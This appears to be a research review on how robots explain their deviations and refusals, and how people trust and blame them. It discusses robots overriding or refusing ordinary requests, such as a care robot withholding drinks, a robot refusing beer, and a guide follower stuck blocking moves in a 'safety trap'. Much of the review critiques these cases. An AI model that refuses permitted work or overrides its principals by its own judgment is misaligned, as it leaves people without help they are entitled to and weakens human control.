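| 1. Current action | The robot's goal, state and intended next step | "Leaving the planned route. Going to room 207 by the east corridor." |
| 2. Reasoning | Why it is doing this, and what limits its options | "Debris blocks the west corridor, and I can't climb over it." |
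| 3. Projected outcome | What it expects to happen, and how uncertain that is | "I should reach room 207 two minutes late. There is a one-in-five chance that the east corridor is blocked too." |

The first level lets the operator know that the robot turned on purpose and where to look for it. The second lets the operator correct a mistake by the robot, for example by replying that a crew cleared the west corridor an hour ago. The third lets the operator decide whether the risk is acceptable and later check the forecast against what happened.

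The riverbed robot announced its turn and gave its reason, which covers the first two levels. It said the new route was faster but didn't say it might be wrong about the ground. A warning about quicksand would have let participants judge the risk before the crossing, though it might also have lowered their trust. Such a warning is useful only if the robot can estimate the risk reasonably well. An invented probability would be worse than none, because people might take it for a measurement.

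In 2013 Lyons, who later led the search-robot experiment, proposed a different division, between information about the robot and information about what the robot understands of its human partner, such as how busy that person is or who is responsible for which task. The three example messages leave out the second kind. An operator may also need to know that the robot turned without asking because it thought they were busy with another robot.

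### What extra detail costs

Extra detail can improve understanding but may add to workload, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index. Explanations did not significantly change scores on this questionnaire in the Minecraft missions or the simulated car, and Kox and colleagues found no added workload at the riverbed.

The car's explanations, like the riverbed robot's, were only a few words long, so they provide little evidence about longer messages. In the Minecraft missions, workload averaged 24.5 out of a possible 30, which left little room on the scale to show an increase. Chiou and colleagues also suggest that communication may displace other work instead of making the task feel harder. If so, researchers would need to measure what people failed to do.

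In a second experiment with 116 people, Nayyar and colleagues had the robot give either its 14-word message about the closest exit or a 64-word message that also described the emergency and how the robot had learned the building's exits. The long message was no more persuasive, with 39% of people following the robot compared with 42% for the short one. It also added 7.5 seconds to the evacuation, a long time when people are escaping a fire. The paper gives a p-value of 0.004 for this delay, but the test statistic it reports corresponds to about 0.05. A delay is plausible because people had more to read, but it is less certain than the reported p-value implies.

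The content of a message may matter more than its length. Du and colleagues describe a driving experiment by Koo and colleagues (2015) in which the car explained how it was acting, why it was acting, or both. People felt best about the car when it told them only why, but they drove most safely when it told them both. They drove least safely when it told them only how.

*Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2023) found a similar problem with partial explanations. Online participants watched videos of robots that failed to complete an inspection. Adding the mission's history to an explanation increased trust and helped people keep an accurate understanding of the robot's behaviour, but only when the explanation also included the context. Some explanations without context left people overconfident in their understanding. For example, "I inspected two tanks and then turned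 back" sounds complete, but people can't tell from it whether the robot was short of power or had met an obstacle.

Showing a summary of the robot's situation may work better than adding text. *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (2025) reports that high-level indicators of the robot's situation reduced people's workload and helped them react faster when they had to switch the robot's level of autonomy. An operator can take in an indicator at a glance, but has to pick a sentence in a chat window out from the other messages.

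### Fitting the explanation to the person

No fixed amount of detail will suit both a new operator and someone who has worked with the robot for a year. One option is to explain only what people are likely to find surprising. When asked about a robot that cleans a kitchen, participants in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) wanted explanations of surprising actions, and preferred short ones that stated the robot's intention and the circumstances behind its decision. In SAT terms, this is the intention from the first level and a brief reason from the second. These are stated preferences, and Koo's drivers show that the explanations people prefer may not help them most.

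The robot could also adapt its explanation to the person's role in the team. *The Influence of Adapting an Agent's Explanation Style* (Kap, 2022), a master's thesis at Delft, reports a simulated search-and-rescue task in which 46 people each led a team that included an artificial agent. For half of them, the agent used the explanation style that people in an earlier survey had ranked best for a team leader in each situation. For the other half, it picked styles at random. The adapted explanations led to higher trust and satisfaction, and people found the agent easier to understand. Kap found no such improvement in situation awareness or team performance.

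Random explanations are a weak comparison, because an agent that keeps changing its style for no reason may confuse people. The adapted agent could have done better simply by using popular explanations consistently. To show that adaptation itself helps, an experiment would have to compare the adapted agent with one that uses the same good style for everybody throughout. It would also need people in different roles, since a style that suits a team leader might suit everybody else equally well.

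A more ambitious approach is to adjust the detail during the mission. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) proposes estimating a person's trust and workload from moment to moment and varying the robot's transparency accordingly. To model trust and workload, the researchers had people work with a robot that searched buildings and advised them whether to wear armour. At the lowest level of transparency, the robot reported only whether it had found gunmen and what it recommended. The middle level added a bar showing how much danger the robot perceived, and the highest also added seven thermal images from inside the building.

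An operator with time to spare could use the images to check the robot's advice, while one under pressure might manage to read only the recommendation. But people under pressure may also be the least able to notice bad advice, so a robot that always shows less when workload rises could remove the evidence just when its operator is relying on the robot most. Keeping the reason short and leaving the images one click away would reduce that risk, although the Minecraft pilot suggests that many operators would never open them.

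## What happens when a robot refuses, and when do people think it right to?

A robot that takes another route is usually still doing what the person asked, but a refusal leaves the request unmet, and the person may have no other way to get the job done. In the firefighting game by Webb and colleagues, half of the tasks needed the robot's help, so players could not complete them alone when it declined to come.

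### A steep drop and two recoveries

The players' average trust ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, were as follows:

| When players rated the robot | Robot said "I'm busy" | Robot said it had to evacuate someone first |
|---|---|---|
| Last rating before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Just after the refusal | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| End of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |

The refusal lowered the robot's score by 3.9 points in one group and 3.2 in the other, which is more than a third of the scale. The silent turn at the riverbed lowered the score by about a sixth of the scale used there. The two studies used different questions, but the larger drop after the refusal makes sense, since the riverbed robot was still leading people to the helicopter while the firefighting robot left players with a fire they couldn't put out.

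By the end, players who had read about the evacuation had regained nearly all of their lost trust, and the others about half. Webb and colleagues suggest that the explanation helped trust recover but didn't reduce the initial loss because people react emotionally to a refusal and think about the reason later.

The difference in recovery has reasonable support, since final ratings differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.026). A randomly chosen player who had read the fuller message would have given a higher final rating than a randomly chosen player from the other group about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. The evidence for a difference in the initial drop is weaker. The drop was 0.6 points smaller with the fuller message, and with 19 people per group the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

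The robot behaved identically in both groups, so its reliability can't explain the final 1.7-point gap. It had also told the truth, since it was helping someone out of the building. Players who read "I'm busy" had to guess whether their teammate had a good reason, and many apparently guessed that it didn't.

It is less clear that the reason itself made the difference, because the fuller message was also more polite. Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) argue that a robot should match the bluntness of a refusal to how wrong the command was. By that standard, someone who asks a teammate for help with a fire has done nothing wrong and deserves a gentle answer. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Why and how robots should say 'no'*, also argue that the phrasing of a refusal matters. The two-word message may therefore have lowered trust by being blunt, in which case the comparison overstates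 how much an explanation adds to a civil refusal.

"I'm busy" is also a reason of sorts. The player learns that the robot has another task, but not that the task matters more than the fire. The experiment therefore compared a vague reason with a specific one, and had no group that received no reason. Scores on the before-and-after questionnaire fell about equally in both groups, so they don't answer the question either.

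Players with more negative personal attitudes towards robots reported less trust after the game (r = −0.38, p = 0.018), but not before it. If the relationship is real, it would matter to anyone choosing who should work with a robot that can refuse. However, it was the only significant result among eight correlations, and a strict correction for eight tests would require a p-value below about 0.006.

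### Five conditions for accepting an instruction

The firefighting robot refused because it had something more urgent to do, but robots can refuse for other reasons too. *Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) lists five conditions that an instruction should meet before a robot accepts it, and each unmet condition is a different reason to refuse.

| Condition | What the robot has to establish | A refusal that fits |
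|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Whether it knows how to do the task | A search robot has no procedure for closing the gas valve it has to close |
| Capacity | Whether it is physically able to do it | A household robot can't fetch a sandwich because its battery is empty |
| Goal priority and timing | Whether it can do it right now | A nursing robot doesn't bring a patient water because another patient nearby shows signs of cardiac arrest |
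| Social role and obligation | Whether its role obliges it to do this for this person | A warehouse robot doesn't let a visitor change its delivery schedule |
| Normative permissibility | Whether the task would break a rule or principle | A robot taxi won't make an illegal U-turn |

The sandwich, the glass of water and the U-turn come from *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that discusses ten such cases.

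These grounds for refusal probably affect different parts of perceived trustworthiness. A robot that doesn't know how to close a valve looks less able, but not disloyal. A robot that puts another patient first may look uncaring to the patient who asked for water, and a robot that won't take orders from a visitor may look more principled to its owner and less helpful to the visitor. No experiment has compared all five grounds.

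Briggs and Scheutz turned the conditions on social role and permissibility into logical rules for a working robot. A robot α adopts a goal φ if it has an obligation to achieve φ and no permission to leave φ undone:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

A robot's obligations depend on its relationship with the person instructing it. It is obliged to pursue a goal its supervisor wants achieved, except for certain goals that only an administrator can set. A goal counts as unsafe if achieving it could harm any agent, including the robot, and the robot may decline unsafe goals.

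The word "possibly" makes even a slight chance of harm grounds for refusal. The rule contains no probabilities and doesn't weigh the harm against what the person stands to gain, so a robot that applied it literally would refuse to enter any burning building. The demonstration avoided this problem because the programmers had specified which hazards counted, such as having no ground ahead.

The demonstration also shows why a specific reason is useful. A person tells a small humanoid robot standing at the edge of a surface to walk forward, and it declines because there is no support ahead. When the person repeats the order, it objects that walking forward is unsafe. The person then promises to catch it, which counts as an exception to the rule about edges, and the robot obeys the next order. A bare "no" would not have told the person what had to change before the robot would obey. But the robot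 accepts the promise without checking it, so a person could make it fall by lying. This was a proof of concept, and nobody measured how people felt about the refusals.

The list of conditions includes priority, but the published rules don't cover it. Slavkovik and colleagues propose ranking the robot's responsibilities. The robot could then decline a request because another duty matters more, or because another robot or person has the stronger responsibility for the task. The firefighting robot's refusal would fit the first reason if its ranking put evacuation above extinguishing fires and the firefighters agreed.

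### Disobeying an order for the sake of its purpose

Some refusals serve the person who gave the order. Briggs and Wasylyshyn (2025), in *Constructive Disobedience and Trust in Human-Agent Interaction*, use the term *constructive disobedience* for disobeying an order to follow a higher rule or the person's underlying intent. They focus mainly on cases where the robot knows something the person doesn't, and believes the person would never have given the order if they had known it.

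The usual model is the guide dog. When its blind handler says "forward" and a car is coming, a trained dog stays where it is. Trainers and roboticists call this *intelligent disobedience*. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, sets out five steps by which a guide robot could do the same:

1. Hold on to a standing goal, such as keeping the handler safe.
2. Work out what the handler wants at the moment, such as reaching the station.
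3. Infer how the handler plans to get there.
4. Check whether that plan is consistent with both goals.
5. If it isn't, mediate by suggesting another plan, asking a question or, if necessary, overriding the order.

Mirsky extends Briggs and Scheutz's work from the single order to the plan behind it. A handler might ask for a left turn that is safe in itself but leads to a crossing the handler can't safely use. A robot that checked only the next action would turn left and refuse ten minutes later at the kerb. One that had recognised the plan could suggest a different route at the corner, when changing course is still easy. On this account, much of the best disobedience would hardly feel like disobedience to the handler, because the robot would speak up before it had to refuse.

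The case for building robots that can refuse starts from human error. In *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us "No"*, published in Scientific American, Briggs and Scheutz point out that people give confused instructions, fail to pay attention and sometimes try to deceive a machine. In *Why robots need to be able to say 'No'*, Scheutz (2016) imagines a more mundane mistake, in which a forgetful owner tells a care robot to wash clothes that have just come out of the washer. Obeying would do little harm, but it wouldn't give the owner anything he wanted.

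### Do people trust the robot that said no?

Briggs and Wasylyshyn tested this with a written scenario about two warehouse robots. Both robots did the same things until a remote worker told each to put down a pallet in front of an emergency exit. One said "Okay" and blocked the exit. The other refused because blocking it would violate safety regulations. The 55 participants came from two US Navy research centres and had an average age of 42, so they were a little more like working operators than the usual student participants.

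Participants trusted the refusing robot more than the obedient one. On a single question about trustworthiness, scored from 0 to 5, the refusing robot averaged 3.75 and the obedient one 2.84. On a seven-point scale of how willing people would be to rely on the robot, the averages were 4.38 and 2.86. Two other trust questionnaires gave the same result.

Briggs and Wasylyshyn also report that people rated the robot lower on "predictable" when it refused, by 0.76 steps on an 11-step scale. Their answers varied so much (a standard deviation of 3.94) that a difference of this size could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.16), but the same researchers found a drop in an earlier experiment, so it may be real. The drop on "performs exactly as instructed" was much clearer, at 2.18 steps, but it simply reflects the fact that the robot refused an instruction.

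People trusted the refusing robot more than the obedient one, but they wished just as much for a good way to monitor its decisions. This answer matters more for anyone who hopes that a sensible robot will need less supervision.

The comparison is biased in favor of the refusing robot in two ways. Readers knew that the pallet would block an emergency exit, so they knew that the refusal was right. The refusing robot also told the worker about the exit, while the obedient one said only one word. On one questionnaire, the two robots' ratings differed most on whether the robot "provides appropriate information". A robot that warned the worker about the exit and then asked whether to go ahead might have earned as much trust as the one that refused, without disobeying.

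Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in a paper also called *When Robots Say No*, asked 54 people, mostly young and based in Ukraine, to rate robots in ten short scenarios. In one, a supervisor told the robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. The robot either complied, refused while expressing concern about harm, or refused and offered a safer alternative, such as fetching a dolly. On a seven-point scale, trust averaged 2.84 for complying, 6.11 for refusing with concern and 6.20 for refusing with an alternative.

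The two refusals scored almost the same, while refusing and complying differed by more than three points. When an order is obviously dangerous, people seem to care much more about whether the robot refuses than how. The firefighting game showed the opposite pattern, because the player's request was reasonable and the player couldn't see why the robot would refuse it. But both refusals in Kuzmenko and Shvai's study included a reason, so the study can't show how people would have judged a plain "no", even to a dangerous order.

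People find it harder to agree about medical and moral cases, and their trust then depends on whether they agree with the robot's decision. Briggs and Wasylyshyn cite an experiment by Laakasuo and colleagues (2023), in which people viewed care robots more favourably if the robots refused to give medicine without the patient's consent. They also cite work by Malle and Phillips (2023), who found that people trusted a robot more when its decision matched their own moral view. If a care robot refuses on principle, a patient's relatives may therefore disagree about whether to trust it.

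### When the robot misreads the situation

In all of these scenarios, the robot is right. The main objection to constructive disobedience is that a robot may misread the danger or the person's intent and then refuse an instruction for no good reason.

Even if a robot is fairly accurate, most of its refusals could be mistaken. Suppose, for illustration, that one order in a hundred is dangerous, and that the robot refuses 95% of dangerous orders and 5% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 orders, it would correctly refuse about 10 and wrongly refuse about 50, so about five out of six refusals would be mistakes. An operator would soon learn to ignore its objections, including the correct ones. The problem arises whenever dangerous orders are rare, as they should be in a trained team.

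Briggs and Wasylyshyn acknowledge that they didn't test unwarranted refusals or missed hazards. They suspect that the trust earned by a perfectly judged refusal is a "precarious peak", and that a robot that often judges badly could be less trusted than one that always obeys. They are now running experiments on this.

Simulations can't fill the gap yet. Kuzmenko and Shvai also trained simulated robots to decide when to refuse, using a formula in place of human trust. The formula raises trust after safe outcomes and explained refusals and lowers it after accidents, but not after unwarranted refusals. One trained robot refused about 19 times per episode. About a fifth of those refusals were unwarranted by the simulation's own standard, yet simulated trust averaged 0.98 out of 1, which is probably higher than real people's trust would have been.

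A robot's mistakes about intent are harder to correct than its mistakes about danger, because it can't check an intention with a sensor. In one of Slavkovik and colleagues' cases, a household robot refuses to bring its owner a beer because he is an alcoholic. The robot could defend this as serving his deeper wish to stay sober, but he might have no such wish, or he might have it and still object to a machine enforcing it. Mirsky recommends starting with settings such as guiding, where the robot and the person can be assumed to share goals. This is a sensible way to begin research, but it leaves harder cases, such as the beer refusal, for later.

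A robot can also recognize every danger correctly and still fail the person it is helping. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models the guide dog's situation as a game between a leader and a follower. At each step the leader proposes an action and the follower obeys or disobeys. The leader knows which actions reach the goal but can't tell harmful actions from merely unhelpful ones. The follower can tell all three kinds apart. The leader gains a point for reaching the goal and loses one for coming to harm. The follower gains a point for blocking a harmful action and loses one for blocking any other.

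The follower's reward does not depend on reaching the goal, which creates what Hornig and Mirsky call a *safety trap*, a set of situations from which no harmless action leads to the goal. For example, a guide robot and its handler might be on a traffic island with fast traffic on every side. The handler keeps proposing to cross and the robot keeps refusing, so the handler stays safe but never gets home. This outcome gives the follower in the game a higher reward, because it earns another point each time it blocks a dangerous proposal.

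Hornig and Mirsky argue that if the goal is reachable from the start, two players who play optimally will still reach it. Their argument is brief, and it isn't clear that it covers every case. Far from the goal, the leader can't tell a step towards it from a step into a trap, and a follower that earns points only by blocking danger has a reason to allow the wrong one. Hornig and Mirsky consider it an advantage that the follower doesn't need to know the goal, because this makes the robot simpler to design. But a robot that doesn't know what the person is trying to achieve can only prevent harm and can't serve the intent behind an order.

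Their model also assumes that the follower never misjudges what is harmful and that the surroundings don't change. They acknowledge that neither assumption holds for a real guide robot.

### Who gets the last word

If robots will sometimes refuse wrongly, people need a way to overrule them. Slavkovik and colleagues propose rules for when a user should be able to do this:

| Why the robot refuses | Can the user overrule it? |
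|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No |
| It would endanger the user | Yes |
| It would endanger other people or the surroundings | No |
| It would damage the robot | In an emergency |
| It would be unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| The robot has a more important task, or the job belongs to someone else | In an emergency |

The rules on danger rest on consent. A surgeon may judge that a risky approach is necessary and accept responsibility for it, but a worker standing next to an industrial robot hasn't agreed to the risk. This is a good principle, but the table applies it inconsistently. People who would receive phishing emails haven't consented either, yet the table lets the user overrule an assistant's refusal to send them because the refusal is an ethical one. The paper also says that a blind owner should not be able to order a robot guide dog into the path of a car, although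 the table lets users overrule refusals that protect only themselves.

Scheutz would give the user less power. He writes in *Why robots need to be able to say no*, the Robohub version of his article, that robots should never perform illegal actions. If a passenger who needs to get to a hospital told a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn, the taxi would drive on to the next junction under Scheutz's rule, whereas Slavkovik and colleagues' rule would let the passenger force the turn and answer for it afterwards. The second rule seems better in this case, but it depends on passengers being honest about emergencies.

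Limited evidence suggests that having the final say over a robot's actions affects people's trust in it. Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid (2025), in *Trustworthy Conflict Resolution in Human-Robot Interactions*, seated 20 people inside a taped line and told them that no robot should cross it. A humanoid robot, which an experimenter secretly controlled, then needed to come closer to read a sheet of paper. It either asked for permission to cross the line or crossed without asking. Each person experienced both versions with and without an explanation. People trusted the robot more when they controlled whether it crossed, while the explanations had no significant effect.

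With 20 people, the study could have missed a moderate benefit from explaining. The explanation was also weak, because the robot said only that it needed information for its next task. When it came too close without asking, it gave this reason afterward. Still, the result contrasts with the driving study by Du and colleagues, in which people had less trust in a car that asked permission than in one that explained its actions in advance. People may be willing to let a car make driving decisions but expect to decide for themselves whether a robot comes within arm's reach.

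### Who gets the blame

A robot's refusal can end badly, for example if a fire spreads while the robot is helping someone else. Most research on blame has used written dilemmas rather than refusals. In the usual dilemma, a runaway train will kill several miners unless somebody diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one.

*I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (Starr, Malle and Williams, 2021) summarises earlier findings by Malle and colleagues from such stories. People apply broadly similar moral standards to humans and robots, but do not always blame them equally. In the first study, people blamed a human repairman more than a robot for sacrificing one miner to save the rest, but blamed a robot more than a human for letting the train run on. In later studies, people often blamed the two about equally for diverting the train but consistently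 blamed the robot more for doing nothing. A Japanese sample showed the same pattern. The robot's appearance also mattered in one study, where only a mechanical-looking robot received more blame for inaction than for action.

A refusal often looks like doing nothing, so if the same pattern holds, people would blame a robot more than a human firefighter for staying with one civilian while others came to harm. But nobody had ordered the robots in these stories to act, and observers may judge a robot more or less harshly when it defies a direct order.

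Starr and colleagues changed the story so that a repairman makes the decision after asking an assistant for advice. The assistant was human for some participants and a robot for others. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average blame for each was:

| The assistant's advice | Human assistant | Robot assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Divert the train | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| Don't divert it | 3.4 | 5.3 |

People blamed the robot more than the human overall, and the difference was clearest when the robot advised against acting. They also trusted the robot less than the human when it gave that advice, but not when it advised diverting the train.

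These averages leave out 38.9% of the 370 people who read about a robot. The researchers excluded them because they wrote that a robot wasn't a proper target of blame. This was sound, since an answer from somebody who rejects the question is hard to interpret, but it means the result describes only people who are willing to blame a robot. If the researchers had counted the excluded participants as giving no blame, the robot's average would have been roughly 2.4, below the human's 3.3. Whether people blame robots more than humans therefore depends on how one counts these participants.

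Work by Hidalgo and colleagues suggests that people judge machines mainly by their results. If so, a robot that refuses for a good reason would get little credit for that reason when the outcome happens to be bad. Kox and colleagues found no sign of this in their small error-or-choice experiment.

*The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments with 3,596 participants in total. Robots that justified a decision by naming the values it upheld met with less disapproval and regained more trust than robots that only explained why they had acted, even when participants disagreed with the decision. People apparently blamed the robot for the particular act but still thought it could make trustworthy decisions. An operator could likewise resent a robot's refusal and still keep working with it.

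The participants who wouldn't blame a robot presumably held somebody else responsible, such as the repairman, the programmers or the mining company. The experiment can't show whom they had in mind, because participants judged only the assistant's blame, and anyone who divided the blame between the assistant and the repairman was excluded. In the search-robot videos by Lyons and colleagues, responsibility seemed to move from the human partner to the robot when the robot left the plan, but the study compared only those two. To find out whether a refusal shifts blame onto developers or the organisations that deploy robots, researchers would have to ask about each of them separately, both after refusals that ended well and after ones that ended badly.

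Slavkovik and colleagues propose that when a user overrules a robot, the robot should state its reasons, and the user should have to show that they have the authority to override it and accept liability for what follows. This would leave a record of who decided, but it could be unfair to an operator with a fire in front of them and a few seconds to respond. They would have to accept legal responsibility to get past a refusal that may itself be a mistake. The proposal also doesn't say who is liable if the operator accepts the refusal and it turns out to be wrong. Mirsky notes that it becomes harder to say who is responsible as robots gain more freedom to override people, and wants human designers to keep ultimate control over the thresholds at which a robot does so. On that view, much of the responsibility for a bad refusal would lie with people who weren't there when it happened.

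## What do operators and focus groups say about robots that depart from the plan?

Most people in these experiments answered questions researchers had written for them, about a robot they would never work with. Interviews and focus groups let people raise their own concerns, and some have included people who do the work. The closest discussion of justified deviation concerns care for older people, where a robot might refuse a request for the user's own good. There is less evidence from search and rescue and from work with remote robots, but those jobs are closer to the missions the experiments simulate.

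### Should a robot refuse to fetch a drink?

*Can a service robot which supports independent living of older people disobey a command?* (Bedaf, Draper and colleagues, 2016) reports on 21 focus groups in the Netherlands, the UK and France. The 122 participants were 55 older people, 30 unpaid carers, most of them looking after relatives, and 37 professionals, including nurses, care workers and managers. Older people, carers and professionals met separately, in groups of three to eight.

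The focus groups discussed a story about Marie, a 78-year-old with leg ulcers that heal better when she moves about. Several times a day her robot, a mobile machine with an arm, suggests a walk to the window. She ignores it because walking is uncomfortable and she fears falling. She also sends it to the kitchen for bottled water, although her nurse wants her to go along and let the robot carry the drinks back. The question was whether the robot should ever refuse to go without her. Refusing would have a sound medical purpose, but it would leave Marie's request unmet until she got up.

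Most of the older participants thought the user should always stay in control. They said the robot should respect people's choices even when those choices were bad for their health. Unpaid carers and professionals mostly agreed, except when the user's mental abilities were failing. Some professionals could also imagine overriding a user for safety.

When a facilitator asked one group of unpaid carers whether the robot should refuse to fetch the drinks, one replied that Marie "might be incapacitated". The robot could mistake inability for unwillingness. Some older participants worried that she would go without drinks and become dehydrated. The professionals agreed that a robot must never harm its user, and Bedaf and colleagues conclude that it would eventually have to give in and fetch the water. The experiments on refusal hardly address this problem. The firefighting robot came back after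 30 seconds, whereas refusing to fetch drinks could be harmless at noon but become dangerous by evening.

The same people also argued the opposite. Several older participants assumed that Marie had agreed to have the robot and said she should therefore cooperate with it. Some unpaid carers would have taken the robot away from a user who ignored it and given it to someone else.

Draper and Sorell (2017), in *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*, analysed what these groups said about Marie and three other invented users. They describe prior agreement as one way participants settled conflicts over the robot. Participants also looked for compromises, or decided what the robot's role was and reasoned from that. They thought a robot acting as a servant had to obey, but one acting as a kind of nurse could decline to help with online poker, because nobody expects a nurse to suggest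 a game. Briggs and Scheutz would have a robot check whether its role obliges it to carry out an instruction, but these participants gave the same robot different roles in different situations, so a designer couldn't settle the matter by picking one role.

The groups were most willing to let the robot overrule Louis, who falls about once a week and doesn't want it to alert his family. The predominant view in every group was that the robot should call for help after a fall, whatever he had told it. As a compromise, participants suggested giving him time to get up first (ten minutes, in one suggestion) and letting him choose whom to alert. Many could accept a robot disobeying to prevent serious harm, but not to improve someone's manners. The groups were much less sympathetic to a robot that withheld help from a woman called Nina until she asked politely, which one older participant called "scary".

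Participants talked about persuasion more than explanation. They doubted that a robot could coax or negotiate as a human carer does, and many assumed that a person would have to explain things to the user on its behalf. A robot can also repeat itself indefinitely, and Draper and Sorell point out that wearing a user down this way would be coercion rather than persuasion. The experiments typically gave one reason per deviation, so they can't show when repeating a good reason becomes nagging.

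The researchers transcribed every session. Draper and Sorell independently coded 12 transcripts for passages that bore on six values, such as autonomy and safety, and for anything new. Colleagues coded the other nine. The groups tended to rank autonomy above every value except safety from serious harm, and raised no entirely new values. This good fit supports Draper and Sorell's list less than it appears to, because they had proposed the six values beforehand and written the scenarios to make those values conflict. The reactions to Louis are more convincing because participants departed from the researchers' view that autonomy should come first.

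### When the dog was right

For *How Can Dog Handlers Help Us Understand the Future of Wilderness Search & Rescue Robots?*, Mott and Williams (2023) held video or phone interviews with three members of volunteer search teams in the western United States. A search dog, like an autonomous robot, can sense things its human partner can't but knows little about the wider mission. The researchers drew their themes from the transcripts rather than from a fixed list of values.

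On his first mission as a dog handler, a man whom the paper calls David was looking for two hikers who had climbed the wrong mountain. His dog wanted to leave the team's assigned area and go up a neighbouring peak, where the men were. Conditions were good for scenting, and David trusted the dog, but the people running the search insisted that the team stay in its area, and he didn't argue. The hikers got home by themselves.

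Another handler, Paul, did argue. At two in the morning he told command he was "98% confident" that his dog was trailing a missing woman up to the continental divide, although witnesses had reported her going the opposite way. Command didn't believe him and, citing safety, ordered him back. The woman had gone up to the divide, and she died before anyone found her.

In most of the experiments, the person who watches the robot turn also has to accept its reason, but in these searches they were different people. David and Paul trusted their dogs, but neither had the authority to change the plan. In their area the county sheriff's office runs every wilderness search, and its officers have often never met the searchers. The handlers said a lot depends on how much control the officer is willing to give up. It also depends on the team's reputation, since there is no universal standard for certifying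 dogs and handlers. A handler has little radio time to explain how scent works. A robot's explanation might likewise have to convince somebody miles away who hears it second-hand.

Other people also rely on the plan. David described a dog that wants to cross from its assigned gully into another team's area. If the handler follows it, the first gully stays unsearched and command may not know, so the handler has to consider radioing the other team or command before moving. Handlers also take over from the dog for reasons it can't understand, such as lightning, a helicopter or another dog nearby. A handler can therefore be right to hold a dog back even when it has correctly sensed where the missing person is.

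Neither story proves that command made a bad decision given what it knew. Going up towards the divide at night was risky even if the dog was right, and nobody can say whether Paul would have reached the woman in time. Handlers are also likely to remember the times the dog was right. The paper contains no comparable story of a dog that confidently led its team the wrong way, though this presumably happens. Three people's memories can show how a justified deviation gets blocked, but they can't show how often this happens.

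Handlers also have training that participants in a 20-minute simulation lack. They practise on double-blind searches, in which neither the handler nor the tester knows where the hidden person is. They learn that scent is harder to follow on hot, dry days, when it rises, than at night, when it flows downhill. They learn to interpret their dogs' odd behaviour. One of David's dogs would sit down whenever it lost the scent and wait for the wind to change back. A stranger might have thought the dog had given up, and David himself sometimes missed what it was doing.

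Blind tests could also give command better evidence of reliability than a handler's word. If a dog or robot makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. Fifty perfect trials rule out only error rates above about 6%. Supporting a claim of 98% reliability would take about 150 trials without a mistake, in conditions like those on the night of the operation. That is a lot of trials for a volunteer with one dog, but a robot's manufacturer could run them.

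Paul expected command to be less sceptical of a robot. If he reported that a robot was following the missing person, he didn't think anyone would "question it for a second". But he had also seen overtrust turn into undertrust when drones impressed everyone in demonstrations and then disappointed on real searches, until people never wanted to use one again. Mott and Williams recommend hands-on blind exercises instead of demonstrations. They also want robots to tell their operators when smoke, dust or poor light may be affecting the robots' perception.

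### Supervising a robot out of sight

People who supervise underwater vehicles or robots on offshore platforms usually can't watch a deviation happen. Contact with an underwater vehicle is intermittent, and its behaviour may have several explanations. Hastie, Robb and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges in Collaborative HRI for Remote Robot Teams*, give the example of an operator who asks, "Why are you spiralling up?" and learns that the vehicle is getting a GPS fix. The manoeuvre is routine, but an operator who didn't expect it might well think something had gone wrong.

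Hastie and colleagues argue that when a robot makes a new plan, its supervisor needs to know the plan's general course, whether it could cause conflicts among robots or with people, and what state the robots will be in along the way, such as their remaining battery charge. The supervisor should then be able to choose between alternative plans, modify one, approve only part of it or redefine the goal. The explanation "The river had dried up" would give the supervisor very little of the information they need. However, this is a position paper, so the list is based on researchers' judgement and earlier work on planning, not interviews with supervisors.

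The supervisors would also be accountable for the outcome, which gives them a reason to want a choice of plans as well as an explanation of the one the robot prefers. Participants in the riverbed mission could approve of the robot's turn without having to answer to anyone for the missed helicopter.

Hastie and colleagues also ran a small experiment with 25 people from their campus rather than working operators. Participants dealt with a simulated emergency on an oil rig, once by choosing which robots to send and once by agreeing to a robot assistant's proposals. Trust did not differ significantly between the two conditions. People who started by agreeing to proposals expected the assistant to make errors less often (a median of 10% of the time, against 20% for the others), but this was one of 14 questionnaire items, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Hastie and colleagues suspect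 that experts may prefer to keep a high level of control throughout.

Supervisors also need explanations in the terms they use. *Bridging the Human-Agent Representation Gap for Decision-Making Explanations in Autonomous Robots* (2025) addresses the problem that people and planning software typically represent a mission differently. A supervisor might ask why the vehicle left the eastern side until last, but the software has only a list of points to visit and no concept of an eastern side. The researchers added concepts of space and time to the software and had people try them in underwater scenarios. This qualitative study indicated that people could use the new concepts in their questions, get more relevant explanations, and better communicate what they wanted from the mission. Supervisors might therefore be able to correct a deviation by asking about it.

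People who work beside a robot may need to know where it is going before they need to know why, since they may have to step aside. Fraune and Knepper, in *But where are you going*, bring together five studies, including one focus group, of workers who share their workplace with mobile robots, and conclude that the robot's motion matters most.

### Who sent the robot?

Cameron and Collins argue that studying only the person and the robot leaves out the deployer, the individual or organisation that puts the robot to use. In their Social Triad model, people's trust in a robot may depend on their opinion of the deployer and their relationship with it. Part of their evidence comes from a focus group on care robots, in which participants built models out of LEGO bricks and explained what the models meant, a method called LEGO Serious Play. The case study illustrates how distrust of a deployer could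 spread to its robot, but doesn't measure how strong the effect is.

Other interviews fit this idea. Paul thought that searchers and sheriff's deputies would have much more confidence in a robot if a team member they knew ran it, rather than a stranger. The care groups mostly accepted that the robot would pass medical information to health professionals, but were concerned about relatives seeing that information. Some professionals were worried too, and one feared that somebody could program the robot to "turn against me" by monitoring their work.

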